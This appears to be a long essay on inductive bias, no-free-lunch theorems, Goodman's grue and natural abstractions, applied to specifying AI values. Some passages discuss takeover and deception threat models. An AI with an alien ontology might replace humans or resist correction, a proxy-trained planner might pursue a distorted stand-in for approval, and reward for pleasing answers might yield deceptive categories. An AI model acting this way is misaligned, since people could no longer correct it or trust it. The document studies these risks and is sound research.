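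By 2020, Wolpert presented the uniform prior as a mathematical tool and denied that the theorems were an argument for adopting it. He still held that nobody can justify cross-validation without an assumption linking the candidate algorithms to the world. He described testing on held-out data as a formalisation of the scientific method, and observed that scientists argue about almost every other bias but never about this one, even though nobody has written down the prior behind it. His position is more modest than the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, and it is hard to dispute as a statement about what mathematics alone can prove.

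### Results that need no average

Part of the result holds without the uniform prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that no algorithm working from data alone is universal, because for each one there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well.

A textbook theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gives a precise version. If the training sample is no larger than half the number of possible instances, then for every learner there is a labelling on which its expected error over all instances is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on it. The proof averages uniformly over all labellings, but it doesn't assume that they are equally likely in practice. At least half the instances are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error over all instances is at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give an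 error of at least 1/4. The other learner always outputs that labelling, whatever the data.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predict the next digit. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds if it makes no more errors after some point. From then on, the sequence matches the learner's predictions, so the finite stretch up to that point determines the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite stretches, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each learner succeeds on only countably many sequences. There are uncountably many infinite sequences, so every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. Belot calls results like this "absolute", in contrast to "measure-relative" ones such as Wolpert's, which depend on how one weights the possible situations.

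Every learner also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the learner fails. In the simplest case, the twin always predicts the opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that some learners are still strictly better than others, although none is best, which conflicts with the slogan that all learners are equivalent. Given a learner and a sequence that defeats it, one can build a new learner that predicts that sequence as long as the data match it, and copies the old learner as soon as they don't. The new learner succeeds everywhere the old one did and on one more sequence.

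Belot extends these results to more forgiving standards of success, such as allowing errors that become vanishingly rare, and to learners that issue probabilities. Failure remains more common by mathematical measures of size suited to each case. However, we can infer little from "incomparably more common" about how often a learner will fail in practice. The set of sequences that computer programs can produce is also countable, so a learner could in principle succeed on all of them by listing them and always predicting with the first one that fits the data so far. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable learner can do this, but the example shows that a countable set of successes could include every sequence a computer could generate.

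### General intelligence

Some people have argued that the theorems make general intelligence impossible, so worries about very capable AI are overblown. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, replies that an AI system needs to do well only in our universe, which is far from random. Its good performance here can be offset by bad performance in universes that don't exist. This reply seems decisive, because the theorems apply to people as much as to machines, and people manage to do science. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly objects that the theorems ignore the world's structure and so imply that general learning is futile, which contradicts experience.

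### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard algorithms take as input both data and a *model*, such as a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. The model supplies the bias, and one can ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model.

*Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose there are K candidates and n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the test cases. Then the expected error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln K / 2n), whatever the source. With 10,000 examples, this margin is about 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and only 2.6 for a million. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the *most* training errors has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's.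 Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it absurd to call these two algorithms equally justified.

This is consistent with the theorem that both have an average error of 1/2, because the best and worst candidates are almost equally bad under the uniform prior. The correct labels are then like a trillion coin tosses, and each of the 1,000 fixed rules will match about half of them, so choosing well among the rules makes almost no difference. The guarantee also implies that picking the best can lose to picking the worst by at most twice the margin, which is under four percentage points here, but can win by nearly 100 points if the candidates include the true rule and its opposite. (This is for error over all cases, but off-training-set error is nearly the same when there are many possible instances.) Wolpert speculated in 2020 that lopsided comparisons of this kind might eventually provide a rationale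 for cross-validation.

He also objects that such guarantees fix the truth and average over the data one might have seen, whereas a user has the data and wants to know the truth. Getting from such a guarantee to a conclusion about the truth requires a prior. The objection is part of an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't settle.

A user defending a model can appeal to facts about the case at hand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor who generalises from a drug trial relies on facts about human bodies, and can give evidence for them. But that evidence rests on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the regress ends in the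 ordinary problem of induction. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar argument about methods for checking whether a model is adequate, since somebody has to choose those methods too.

They acknowledge that their account fits deep learning least well. A large neural network can represent practically any continuous function, so the set of functions it could learn is too broad to serve as its bias. Many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure (stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error) tends to find particular kinds. The bias therefore depends on the problem as well as on the network and the procedure. No user has chosen this bias as a model, so people have to find out by experiment how a trained network will treat cases outside its training data.

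## The case that a learner's categories cannot be relied on

If experiments are the only way to find out how a network treats cases outside its training data, its designers can't assume that its categories match theirs. Pessimists go further and expect a mismatch, at least for the categories that matter most. The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic. Their case combines an old argument about examples, which is hard to dispute, with a more speculative one about how very capable systems would represent the world.

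### More rules than examples can exclude

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) borrows a textbook example about good days for tennis. Each day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), which makes 24 kinds of day. A learner sees three of them. Two are sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak wind, and both are good for tennis. The third is rainy, cold and humid with strong wind, and is not good for tennis.

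Suppose the learner considers only rules that fix some attributes and ignore the others, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 such rules, plus the rule "never play", and six of these 109 fit the three days. A learner that considers every possible set of the 24 kinds of day starts with 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 rules, of which 2,097,152 fit the three days. Half of those accept any given one of the other 21 kinds of day, as with the objects missing from the tree team's photographs.

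The restricted format excluded 16,777,107 rules before any evidence arrived, and the evidence then excluded 103 more. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias". The restriction also prevents this learner from ever finding "Play if it is sunny or warm", which fits all three days but isn't among the 109 rules the format allows.

Yudkowsky estimates that with forty yes/no attributes, 64 well-chosen examples could still identify one rule in the restricted format. Without the restriction, there are 2^(2⁴⁰) possible rules, a number with about 330 billion digits. A billion labelled examples would reduce the exponent 2⁴⁰ by less than 0.1%. A photograph contains far more than forty bits.

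These numbers show that the labels play only a small part in determining which rule a trained system learns. They don't show that the system will probably learn a bad rule. That would follow only if it were equally likely to learn any rule that fits the labels, and no useful learner works that way.

### Grue

Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) illustrates the problem with two rules. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines an object as *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the two rules conflict about any emerald first observed after that date.

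Waiting doesn't solve the problem. If the date is 2030 and the emeralds of 2031 are green, that refutes this version of grue but not the version with a date of 2040. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, puts the point formally. Let f be any test that answers 1 or 0 given a record x of observations, and choose a large number N. Define

f′(x) = f(x) if x has length at most N, and 1 − f(x) if x is longer.

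No record of length N or less can distinguish f from f′, and N can be chosen to exceed the length of any finite record. The paper resolves its own version of the puzzle by noting that its theorem about prediction applies only in the long run, once an observer has seen enough. That is a good answer for an observer who never stops learning, but the team with the tree photographs stops at some finite number and then uses the system, which may not have seen enough by then.

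People often reply that "green" is simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman's answer, as Scott Aaronson describes it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), is that simplicity depends on the language, as it did with the three ducks. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue and observed before the date, or green and not observed before it), the definition of "green" mentions a date.

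Goodman concluded that "green" is better only because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have relied on it in many past predictions. Cameron Buckner, who connects the riddle to machine learning in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), notes that this entrenchment may be a historical accident. If so, a machine with a different history has no reason to share it. However, a language model learns largely from human text, which uses "green" constantly and "grue" almost never, so it inherits much of the entrenchment. The riddle is more worrying for systems that learn from sensors or from trial and error.

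Aaronson suspects that the riddle is more about the world than about language, and that people whose basic concepts fit the world badly should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that there is a neutral perspective on the two vocabularies, although nobody can be certain of having it. Either idea might rule out grue. But the pessimists' case requires only two categories that agree on everything in the training data and differ elsewhere, and the boundary doesn't have to be a date. For a system trained on photographs of parks in July, "leafy mass on a trunk" is related to "tree" as "grue" is to "green", but it isn't a contrived category.

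### Foreign ontologies

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that he would share most of Yudkowsky's views on AI if he stopped believing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. He cites Yudkowsky's description of the thinking of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", which comes from a list of reasons to expect disaster.

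Wentworth then considers what would follow if people built systems far better than themselves at achieving goals, and human concepts had no faithful translation into those systems' ontologies. Instructions couldn't work as intended, because nothing inside the systems would correspond to what the instructions mean. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would preserve whatever its nearest category covers, and might replace people with something that takes fewer resources to maintain. Researchers who examined its internals would find only loose correlations with human concepts. Even corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, would fail unless it happened to be an unusually natural concept. Wentworth says he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

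Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a faithful translation would be very long, and says that "no faithful translation" is a simplification of this. The length matters because the specification has to supply the translation. If a category takes L bits to describe in the system's own terms, there may be 2ᴸ candidates of that length, and singling out one of them generally takes at least L yes/no labels. A team could easily label enough examples for a few hundred bits, but if the translation of "harm" took a trillion bits, no team could, even if it knew every correct answer.

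Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more moderate view. He expects an AI's ontology to overlap noticeably with ours where it only has to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, a system that has nothing like effort may have no category "easy to understand", but might have separate categories for how well each of seven methods works on a problem. He puts human values and corrigibility in this last group. Another commenter, explaining a similar reading of Yudkowsky, gives "awe" and "laughter" as examples of categories that are natural only for minds built like ours.

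This version is much harder to refute, because finding the concept "tree" inside a network is no evidence against it. One reply is that a system can't predict people well without representing what they value. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, extends this to values that people profess but don't act on, because people use those values to understand themselves, which partly shapes their behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo points out that two people's concepts also differ, and asks how much difference is too much. Pessimists need to answer this question rather than just call a system's concepts "alien".

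In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives three reasons to expect AI systems to learn unfamiliar concepts. There may be many ways to divide up reality, more useful concepts than ours may exist, and the underlying truth may be very different from our picture of it. Limited computing power is a reason to expect more familiar concepts, since using quantum mechanics to calculate a cannonball's path would take too much computation to be practical. But Del Rivo expects this limit to matter less as systems become more advanced. A system may also invent categories for its own activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

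These reasons have different consequences, although pessimists often use them together. If reality can be divided up in many ways, capable systems should differ from one another as well as from us. But if some concepts are simply better than ours, capable systems should come to share those concepts and differ only from us. One of Wentworth's commenters expects something like the second outcome, because they think a much lower rate of prediction error than ours requires a different ontology. Such a system could still represent human concepts, but only as part of its account of how people think.

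### A predictor without human concepts

Wentworth argues that a system could deal successfully with people without using their concepts. His example, a more extreme version of his forest of molecules, is an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic objects of modern particle physics. To hold a conversation, the AI would calculate what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker could make, then emit the sound with the best result. It could pass an exam by predicting the examiner's marks, without using the concepts in the questions. But, as with the trees, someone would have to express "improve this company" in the model's own terms before it could become the AI's goal.

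One commenter suggested that, since the AI can predict whether a person would call something an improvement, it could be told to go by that. Another replied that this works only while there is a person to predict. Suppose an AI learns to propose tree-felling plans that a forester would approve, by predicting which plans a real forester will tick during training. Later it makes plans for forests that no forester will inspect. "What the forester would approve" now has to refer to something in the AI's model, and training has ensured only that it matched the ticks when a forester was there to make them. In a model made of quantum fields, it might be a pattern of ink on one desk. Nobody knows what such a pattern implies for an uninspected forest, so the AI would be pursuing a distorted stand-in for the forester's judgement.

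Ebenezer Dukakis objects in the same thread that a system trained to predict text gets constant practice at extracting people's opinions from its model, so one could ask it what a simulated philosopher would say about a new case. He also expects that training on so much English text would give the system a solid translation between its ontology and ours. The reply was that developers usually draw their test examples from the same source as the training data, so the tests might not reveal a bad translation, just as photographs from the same parks would not reveal a bad category of tree. A good translation and a bad one could therefore get the same score, though this doesn't make the bad one likely.

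David Jilk poses a dilemma for pessimists. A system that shared no concepts with us couldn't understand our physics books, so it would have to rediscover science by slow experiment, and people could switch it off in the meantime. If it shared enough concepts to use our science, it would probably understand our values too. This is a strong argument against the view that a system's concepts would be totally alien, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky's moderate version, in which a system understands electrons but has no category for "easy to understand".

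The quantum example is weak as a forecast. Wentworth says he is playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect a strong AI to simulate the world this way. The example assumes unlimited computing power. A real system needs shortcuts, and human concepts are shortcuts, so the system might end up with many of the same ones.

### Quine and identical behaviour

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even complete agreement in behaviour doesn't determine what words mean. As Nick Bostrom summarises the thesis in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, people could write manuals for translating a foreign language that all fit the empirical facts and still differ radically. In Quine's example, a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two always occur together. Asking the speaker to count gavagais doesn't help,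 because a translator can compensate by adjusting the translations of "same" and "one".

Much of this indeterminacy is harmless for value specification. If two readings of a system's concepts agree on everything it would do in every possible situation, its designers lose nothing by not knowing which is right. If the readings disagree about some situation, the problem is the same as with grue. Bostrom himself thinks that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high. *AI alignment as a translation problem* no longer includes a paragraph about Quine, which was removed on the grounds that the argument showed only that nobody can be 100% certain an AI is safe.

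Which variables a system stores matters more for setting its goal by editing its internals than for prediction. Suppose one system stores each tree's height h and girth g in metres, and another stores s = h + g and d = h − g. Since h = (s + d)/2 and g = (s − d)/2, the two systems can make identical predictions about every tree. But a team that picks one stored variable and makes the system maximise it could get tall trees from the first system, and trees that are bulky but not necessarily tall from the second. The second system still has all the information about height, and a short formula recovers it. Yudkowsky's worry, as Wentworth describes it, is about cases where the formula is very long.

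### What the theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems average over a uniform prior, which is false of our world. Pessimists don't need it. It is enough that several biases predict well and disagree where the specification must hold. Yudkowsky's three tennis days already provide an example:

| Day | Label | "Play if warm" | "Play if sunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, warm, humid, strong wind | play | play | play |
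| Sunny, warm, humid, weak wind | play | play | play |
| Rainy, cold, humid, strong wind | don't play | don't play | don't play |
| Sunny, cold, humid, weak wind | none yet | don't play | play |

A rule based on sunshine and a rule based on warmth are both short, and both will do well wherever sunshine and warmth go together. If every sunny day in a summer is warm and every other day is cold, a thousand more days from that summer won't distinguish the two rules, but a cold, sunny morning in January will.

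The regularity in the world that makes learning possible also creates plausible alternatives to the designers' category, so it doesn't remove this problem and in one way causes it. Both rules, for example, succeed because sunshine warms the air.

The theorems imply that no method, however clever, can choose between "warm" and "sunny" from these three days without some bias. They don't show how common such pairs are, or how much the disagreements matter. In this case, one labelled example of a cold, sunny day is enough to settle the choice. So the pessimist has to claim that, for important categories, many disagreements will remain that designers don't think of or can't label correctly. No theorem establishes this claim, which is about the world and training methods.

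### What pessimists should expect to find

The arguments make different predictions about trained systems:

- If examples leave categories open, systems with equal scores on familiar cases should disagree with one another on unusual ones.
- If translations are long, no short formula should recover a human category from a system's internal variables and keep working on unfamiliar cases.
- If Yudkowsky's moderate version is right, the match with human categories should be closest for physical things and worst for concepts that depend on the workings of human minds.
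- If better concepts are alien, the match with human categories should get worse as systems become more capable, even if the systems increasingly agree with one another.

Agreement between AI systems is therefore evidence against the claim that examples don't determine a learner's categories, but not against the claim that better concepts are alien to us. Agreement with people counts against both claims, unless the systems copied their concepts from people. One of Wentworth's commenters pointed out that human-like concepts are unsurprising in models that learned by predicting text from the internet. A better test would use systems trained on data that people had neither described nor selected. Even photographs usually don't qualify, because people choose what to photograph.

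## The reply that the world's statistics fix the categories

The pessimists' argument counts the rules that fit a set of labels. But learners usually see much more than labels, and what they see is not spread evenly over everything that could exist. Many animals have feathers and beaks, many have fur and teeth, and hardly any have feathers and udders. Anyone trying to predict such a world will do better with some groupings than with others, whatever they would like to be true. Yudkowsky himself made this point in 2008, and Davis developed it from 2019.

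### Things as points

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky treats every object as a point in a space with at least one dimension for each of its characteristics. A robin has one coordinate for its mass (about 0.07 kg), another for its volume, and millions for its DNA. In this space, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters close together, with penguins and ostriches further out. Yudkowsky thinks this structure existed before the category "bird", which people formed by observing it. There may be no property that all birds have and nothing else has. "Feathered flying things" is still a good enough definition if it directs a listener to the right cluster, even though penguins can't fly.

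Davis adds an agent with interests. Nobody can construct the whole space, because nobody can list every property of a thing, but an agent can construct a smaller space from the variables it wants to predict. Its values determine which variables those are. After that, the clusters depend on how things are distributed, not on what the agent wants. Davis compares this to drawing maps. A political map can leave out all mountains because its readers don't need them, but a map of mountains is worse if its maker leaves out Mount Everest because their sister died climbing it.

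This is how Davis can say that the sailors who grouped dolphins with fish and the biologists who group them with mammals are both right. In his miniature version, a dolphin is the point [1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2]. Suppose the first two numbers describe body shape and the last two describe reproduction, and that a typical fish is at [1, 2, 2, 1] and a typical mammal at [8, 9, 9, 10]. On body shape, the dolphin is 0.14 units from the fish and 9.8 from the mammal. On reproduction, it is 11.6 from the fish and 0.22 from the mammal. The sailors go by the first two numbers and the biologists by the last two, but they agree on the values of all four.

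### What a bad category costs

Davis imagines two kinds of object, Foos clustered around [1, 2, 3] and Quuxes clustered around [2, 4, 6]. Someone who counts both kinds as Foos sees an object whose first coordinate is 2 and has to predict the other two. A typical Quux has 4 and 6. But if the two kinds are equally common, the person will predict the averages of the merged category, (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. Observing the 2 doesn't help, because in this kind of model an observation affects other predictions only through what it implies about category membership, and both kinds are now in the same category.

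The person might object that they will call the object a Foo and still predict 4 and 6. Davis answers that they have changed their vocabulary but kept their old categories, because the knowledge that a 2 goes with a 4 and a 6 must still be somewhere in their mind. The same could happen in an AI system, so its word for a group of things may not reveal which categories it uses to predict them.

The system must store the knowledge somehow, but it needn't store it as a category. In both of Davis's clusters, the second number is twice the first and the third is three times the first. Given a first number of 2, a system that stored this rule would predict 4 and 6 without distinguishing Foos from Quuxes. If the clusters had some spread, it would do slightly worse than a system with both categories. For a Quux whose first number was 2.1, it would predict 4.2 and 6.3, when 4 and 6 are still the best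 guesses. So accurate prediction favours having two categories, but the advantage shrinks as the clusters get tighter, and a system that predicts well but not optimally might never form them.

Job titles provide an example in which we can measure the cost of a bad category in bits. Suppose jobs vary in complexity, pay, authority and prestige of title, and each of these is either high or low. Two thirds of jobs are low on all four and one third are high on all four. The *Shannon entropy* of a variable, written H, is the average number of bits needed to record its value. For pay, it is

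H(pay) = ⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

The title has the same entropy. So does the pair of pay and title, because anyone who knows one can work out the other. The *mutual information* between them, which is the average number of bits that one provides about the other, is

I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Companies then notice that people like impressive titles, so they give half of the low-paid jobs a high title and change nothing else. One third of jobs now have low pay and a low title, one third have low pay and a high title, and one third have high pay and a high title. Pay and title each still have an entropy of 0.918 bits. But the pair now has three equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the mutual information falls to about 0.252 bits. A title like "Vice President" used to guarantee high pay, but now only half the jobs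 with a high title are highly paid.

The new title still predicts what will appear on the business card and the staff list. Davis objects that it predicts little else, so a category based on it is "thin".

### Scoring categories instead of counting predicates

In the 2019 exchange about the ugly duckling theorem, Davis said that redefining "white" to include the black duck can't help anyone who wants to do something about the ducks. To make this precise, suppose that Watanabe's two white ducks, A and B, weigh 3.0 and 3.2 kg, and the black duck, C, weighs 1.0 kg. We sort the ducks into two groups and guess that each duck weighs the average for its group. If we group them by whether they are white, the average squared error is about 0.007. If we group them by whether they are "first or not white", which puts A with C, it is about 0.667.

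Watanabe's proof counts these two predicates equally, and this example doesn't contradict it. The ducks' weights determine the ranking. If B and C swapped weights, "first or not white" would become the better category, however contrived it sounds in English. So Davis needs a variable to predict, a measure of error, and the actual distribution of things, but he doesn't need to rank all possible predicates or find a privileged language in which to state them.

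But we have already weighed all three ducks. To predict a fourth duck's weight from their clusters, we have to assume that it comes from the same distribution, and the no-free-lunch theorems still apply to that step.

### Are boundaries a matter of purpose?

Davis imagines an opponent who says that nature has "joints" only where we care about them, so drawing boundaries is a matter of values. He replies that we call something a joint because it helps us think about the things we care about, which is a different claim. Commenters on *Blegg Mode* (2019), his short story about a factory worker who sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") from red cubes ("rubes"), raised similar objections. One argued that there is no single ranking of maps by how well they match reality, since the best projection of the Earth depends on what you want to do with it. Another gave the example of uranium, which people already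 had a category for when they found that they sometimes needed to distinguish uranium-235 from uranium-238.

Davis can accept both points. A purpose made the difference between the two kinds of uranium worth noticing, but the number of neutrons in an atom determines which kind it is.

A later discussion raised a harder case for Davis, a hypothetical device that makes everybody in a house hallucinate a fireplace. Davis agrees that people who care only about the experience could reasonably group it with wood-burning and electric fireplaces. The commenter who invented the example then asked why "things the manufacturer's chief executive wants us to treat as fireplaces" shouldn't be a variable too, if the executive is our friend and we care about his feelings. If an agent can choose any variables it likes, it can present any wish about how to categorize things as a choice of what to attend to.

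Davis answers that such a category is as thin as the inflated job title. This seems right for anyone with many things to predict, who will gain almost nothing from the chief executive's variable. But it doesn't rule out an agent that has been given a reason to care about the label itself. Davis describes such a case in a 2021 essay, where the programmer of the sorting system owns a share of the factory's supplier, which is paid $2 for each object the system reports as a blegg and $1 for each rube. If we score categories by squared error alone, the natural boundary between bleggs and rubes scores best. If we subtract the supplier's revenue in cents from the error, a contorted boundary that takes in more "bleggs" does better, with a score of −151.57 against −142.62 for the natural one (lower is better).

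Davis regards the contorted boundary as a form of deception. The example shows that the world fixes an AI system's categories only to the extent that training rewards accurate prediction. If people reward a system for answers that please them, its categories may become contorted in the same way.

### Are categories only shortcuts?

Another commenter on the story thought that categories had no deep significance. The worker can observe some properties X of an object but not others, Y, and should put it in bin A instead of bin B exactly when

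E[U_A(X, Y) | X] > E[U_B(X, Y) | X],

meaning that bin A has the higher expected utility given what the worker can see. No category appears in this formula. Davis agreed, but said that he was interested in agents with limited computing power. He also admitted that the story relied on intuition about why such agents need categories.

In the 2021 essay's model, each object has one of eight degrees of blueness and one of eight degrees of "eggness", and either contains the metal vanadium or doesn't. A full table of probabilities has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. But if the properties are independent of one another within each of three categories (blegg, rube and other), 57 numbers are enough. For twenty properties with eight levels each, the full table would have 8²⁰ entries, over a billion billion, while the three categories would need only 483 numbers.

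The commenter is right that categories are shortcuts. This hardly weakens Davis's view, but it allows for different shortcuts. As the commenter pointed out, a worker's categories could simply be the branches of a sorting procedure, and the best procedure depends on factors such as the cost of running the metal scanner.

These shortcuts also work only because the objects are clumped together. Davis accepts that if the factory received plenty of bluish-purple rounded cubes and reddish-purple squarish eggs, the best procedure would probably give each object a score and apply a threshold. Wherever the threshold was, many objects would lie just on either side of it. Woody plants are like this, because they come in every size from heather to redwood. The tree team may learn from the distribution that an oak differs from a telegraph pole, but they will have to decide for themselves where shrubs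 end and trees begin. They could just pick a height for trees, but it's much less obvious what to measure for a category like harm.

### Who chooses the distance?

Yudkowsky arranged his birds using a distance that matches human judgements of similarity as closely as possible. His picture therefore can't show that a learner without those judgements would find the same clusters.

Davis's own choice of measure is also open to question. Suppose a number from 1 to 8 is drawn at random, and you can learn either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is in the lower or upper half. Either answer eliminates half the possibilities, so each provides one bit. But learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the expected squared error of your best guess only from 5.25 to 5, while learning which half it is in reduces it to 1.25. The second grouping looks far better only because squared error treats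 2 as close to 3. If your decision depends on whether the number is even, 2 is more like 8 than like 3. Davis concedes in a comment that the choice of feature is "doing all the work" here, and that he has no proof that squared error is the right measure.

Some clusters remain when the measure changes. In the factory, knowing whether an object is a blegg, a rube or something else reduces the expected squared error from 13.63 to 1.38, while the contorted categories reduce it only to 4.12. If we leave out colour, the error starts at 6.94 and falls to 0.69 with the natural categories and 1.81 with the contorted ones. The grouping of Davis's dolphin is less robust. On all four numbers together, the dolphin is closer to the mammal (9.8 units, against 11.6 for the fish). If differences in body shape count double, it is closer to the fish (11.6 units, against 19.5 for the mammal).

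So a designer who relies on the world to fix a category is betting that the category is more like "blegg" than like "fish". That seems a good bet for oaks, but it is harder to know whether it is for categories such as harm, where people disagree about which differences count.

### The circle

For value specification, the most serious problem is that the agent's values choose the variables in the first place. Both halves of the difficulty appear in the essay *What’s a good ontology?* (2015). It proposes that an agent evaluates a situation by adding up the values of the concepts that apply to it:

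value of a situation = Σₙ V(n) · f(n),

where V(n) is the value that the agent gives to concept n, and f(n) measures how strongly the situation activates that concept. For someone standing a few yards from a lion, the active concepts include "tan", "lion" and "danger". The agent must already have concepts in order to have values of this kind. But when the essay asks what makes a set of concepts good, its answer is that they are good relative to the agent's values.

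People can tolerate this circularity because they acquire their concepts and values together and adjust each to fit the other. Designers are in a worse position, as one of Davis's own examples shows. Cyanide and hemlock count as poisons because we care about human health, and the category's boundary depends on the details of human biochemistry. Theobromine, found in chocolate, is safe for people in normal amounts but can kill dogs. A mind that studied chemicals but never encountered a human would have no reason to group them this way.

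Suppose a team wants a system to avoid poisoning people. The system can't have this goal without the category "poison", and it won't form the category unless it attends to human health. If its goals alone determine what it attends to, it needs something like the goal before the team can give it the goal. Davis's account therefore doesn't simply carry over to AI systems, though he never claimed to solve this problem.

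Agents with opposite goals can still need to predict the same things, which weakens the circle. A murderer and a doctor both need to know which substances kill people, and at what dose, so both need the category "poison". Developers can also train a system on a prediction task of their choice before giving it a goal, so its goals don't have to select its variables. A system that has to predict what happens to hospital patients will need to distinguish poisons from other substances, whether or not it has a goal concerning their recovery.

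The tree team could use this. Their system learned "leafy mass on a trunk" from photographs taken in July. If it also had to predict what each object would look like at various times over the next year, it would have to distinguish a bonsai from a plastic ficus, and a bare beech from a telegraph pole. The team would only need to guess that growth and the seasons are relevant to what they care about, which is far easier than defining "tree", and they wouldn't need to label any extra photographs.

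But a prediction task has its own weighting of errors, which depends partly on how common each kind of object is. Suppose a fraction p of all objects are Quuxes and the rest are Foos. The centres of the two clusters differ by 2 on the second coordinate and 3 on the third, so merging them adds (2² + 3²) · p(1 − p) = 13p(1 − p) to the expected squared error on those coordinates. This is 3.25 when the two kinds are equally common, but only about 0.013 when one object in a thousand is a Quux. A system with limited capacity may then reduce its total error more by using that capacity on something else, even if Quuxes are the only objects its designers care about. The designers could make errors on Quuxes count for more, but only if they can already pick out the Quuxes, which brings back a small version of the circularity.

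A system that learns only by trial and error from a reward may have no separate prediction task to help fix its categories. It learns to track whatever affects the reward, so the circle applies almost in full.

Shared tasks also help less with some categories than with others. Almost anyone dealing with people has to anticipate the effects of poisoning, but, as Davis notes, a non-human agent would have no motive of its own to work out what is funny. A system that predicts conversations will still need some variable for when people laugh. However, it may predict laughter by modelling people's reactions, without seeing the same similarities between jokes that people see, and its predictions could then differ from people's judgements of a new joke. This fits Yudkowsky's more moderate position, in which the match is worst for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings.

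Even in hospital records, somebody chose the columns. Davis later asked how a system that receives only camera pixels would find any variables to cluster. Wentworth answers that the variables also come from the world.

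## The claim that the world also supplies the variables

In 2021, Davis put this problem to Wentworth using ten pairs of numbers, beginning (6.94, 3.96), (1.44, −2.83) and (5.04, 1.1). He had drawn the first number in each pair from a bell curve centred on 2 and the second from one centred on −1. He could see how an AI might notice this pattern and form a concept for it, but the data had arrived already sorted into pairs. He asked how the AI would learn to do the sorting itself, and whether it was enough to search camera pixels for transformations that reveal patterns of conditional independence. Wentworth answered that this was roughly right. The AI would look for features that make the pixels independent of one another, then for higher-level features that make those features independent, and so on.

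If this is right, an agent doesn't need values to choose its variables, which would remove the circularity in Davis's account. A commenter suspected that this explanation is incomplete, and that people are born with many rules about which features to look for. His example was pi-GAN, a program that learns three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures. It can do this because its designers built in the assumption that pictures show such scenes.

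### Conditional independence

Suppose half the objects beside a road are trees and half are telegraph poles. Of the trees, 90% sway in the wind and 90% are greener in May than in March. Of the poles, 10% are loose and sway, and 10% have ivy growing on them and turn greener. Within each kind, the two properties are independent.

Someone who can't tell trees from poles will still find that the properties go together. Half of all objects turn greener in May, but 82% of those that sway do. Once you know that an object is a tree, though, the chance that it turns greener is 90% whether or not it sways. The properties are *conditionally independent* given the kind of object. In general, X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given a variable Λ if

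P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Clustering is a special case. A standard method assigns points to bell-shaped clusters so that the points in each cluster are independent of one another given the cluster's mean and variance. Davis now wondered whether conditional independence is what matters, and whether his choice of squared error matters as little as the base of a logarithm. Wentworth thought this was basically right.

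Conditional independence alone can't pick out a variable, because too many variables produce it. For example, X₁ and X₂ are always independent given X₁, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about X₁. An agent could therefore "explain" the connection between two photographs by memorising one of them.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add a second condition. A *natural latent* over X₁ and X₂ is a variable Λ that satisfies both:

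- *Mediation:* X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.

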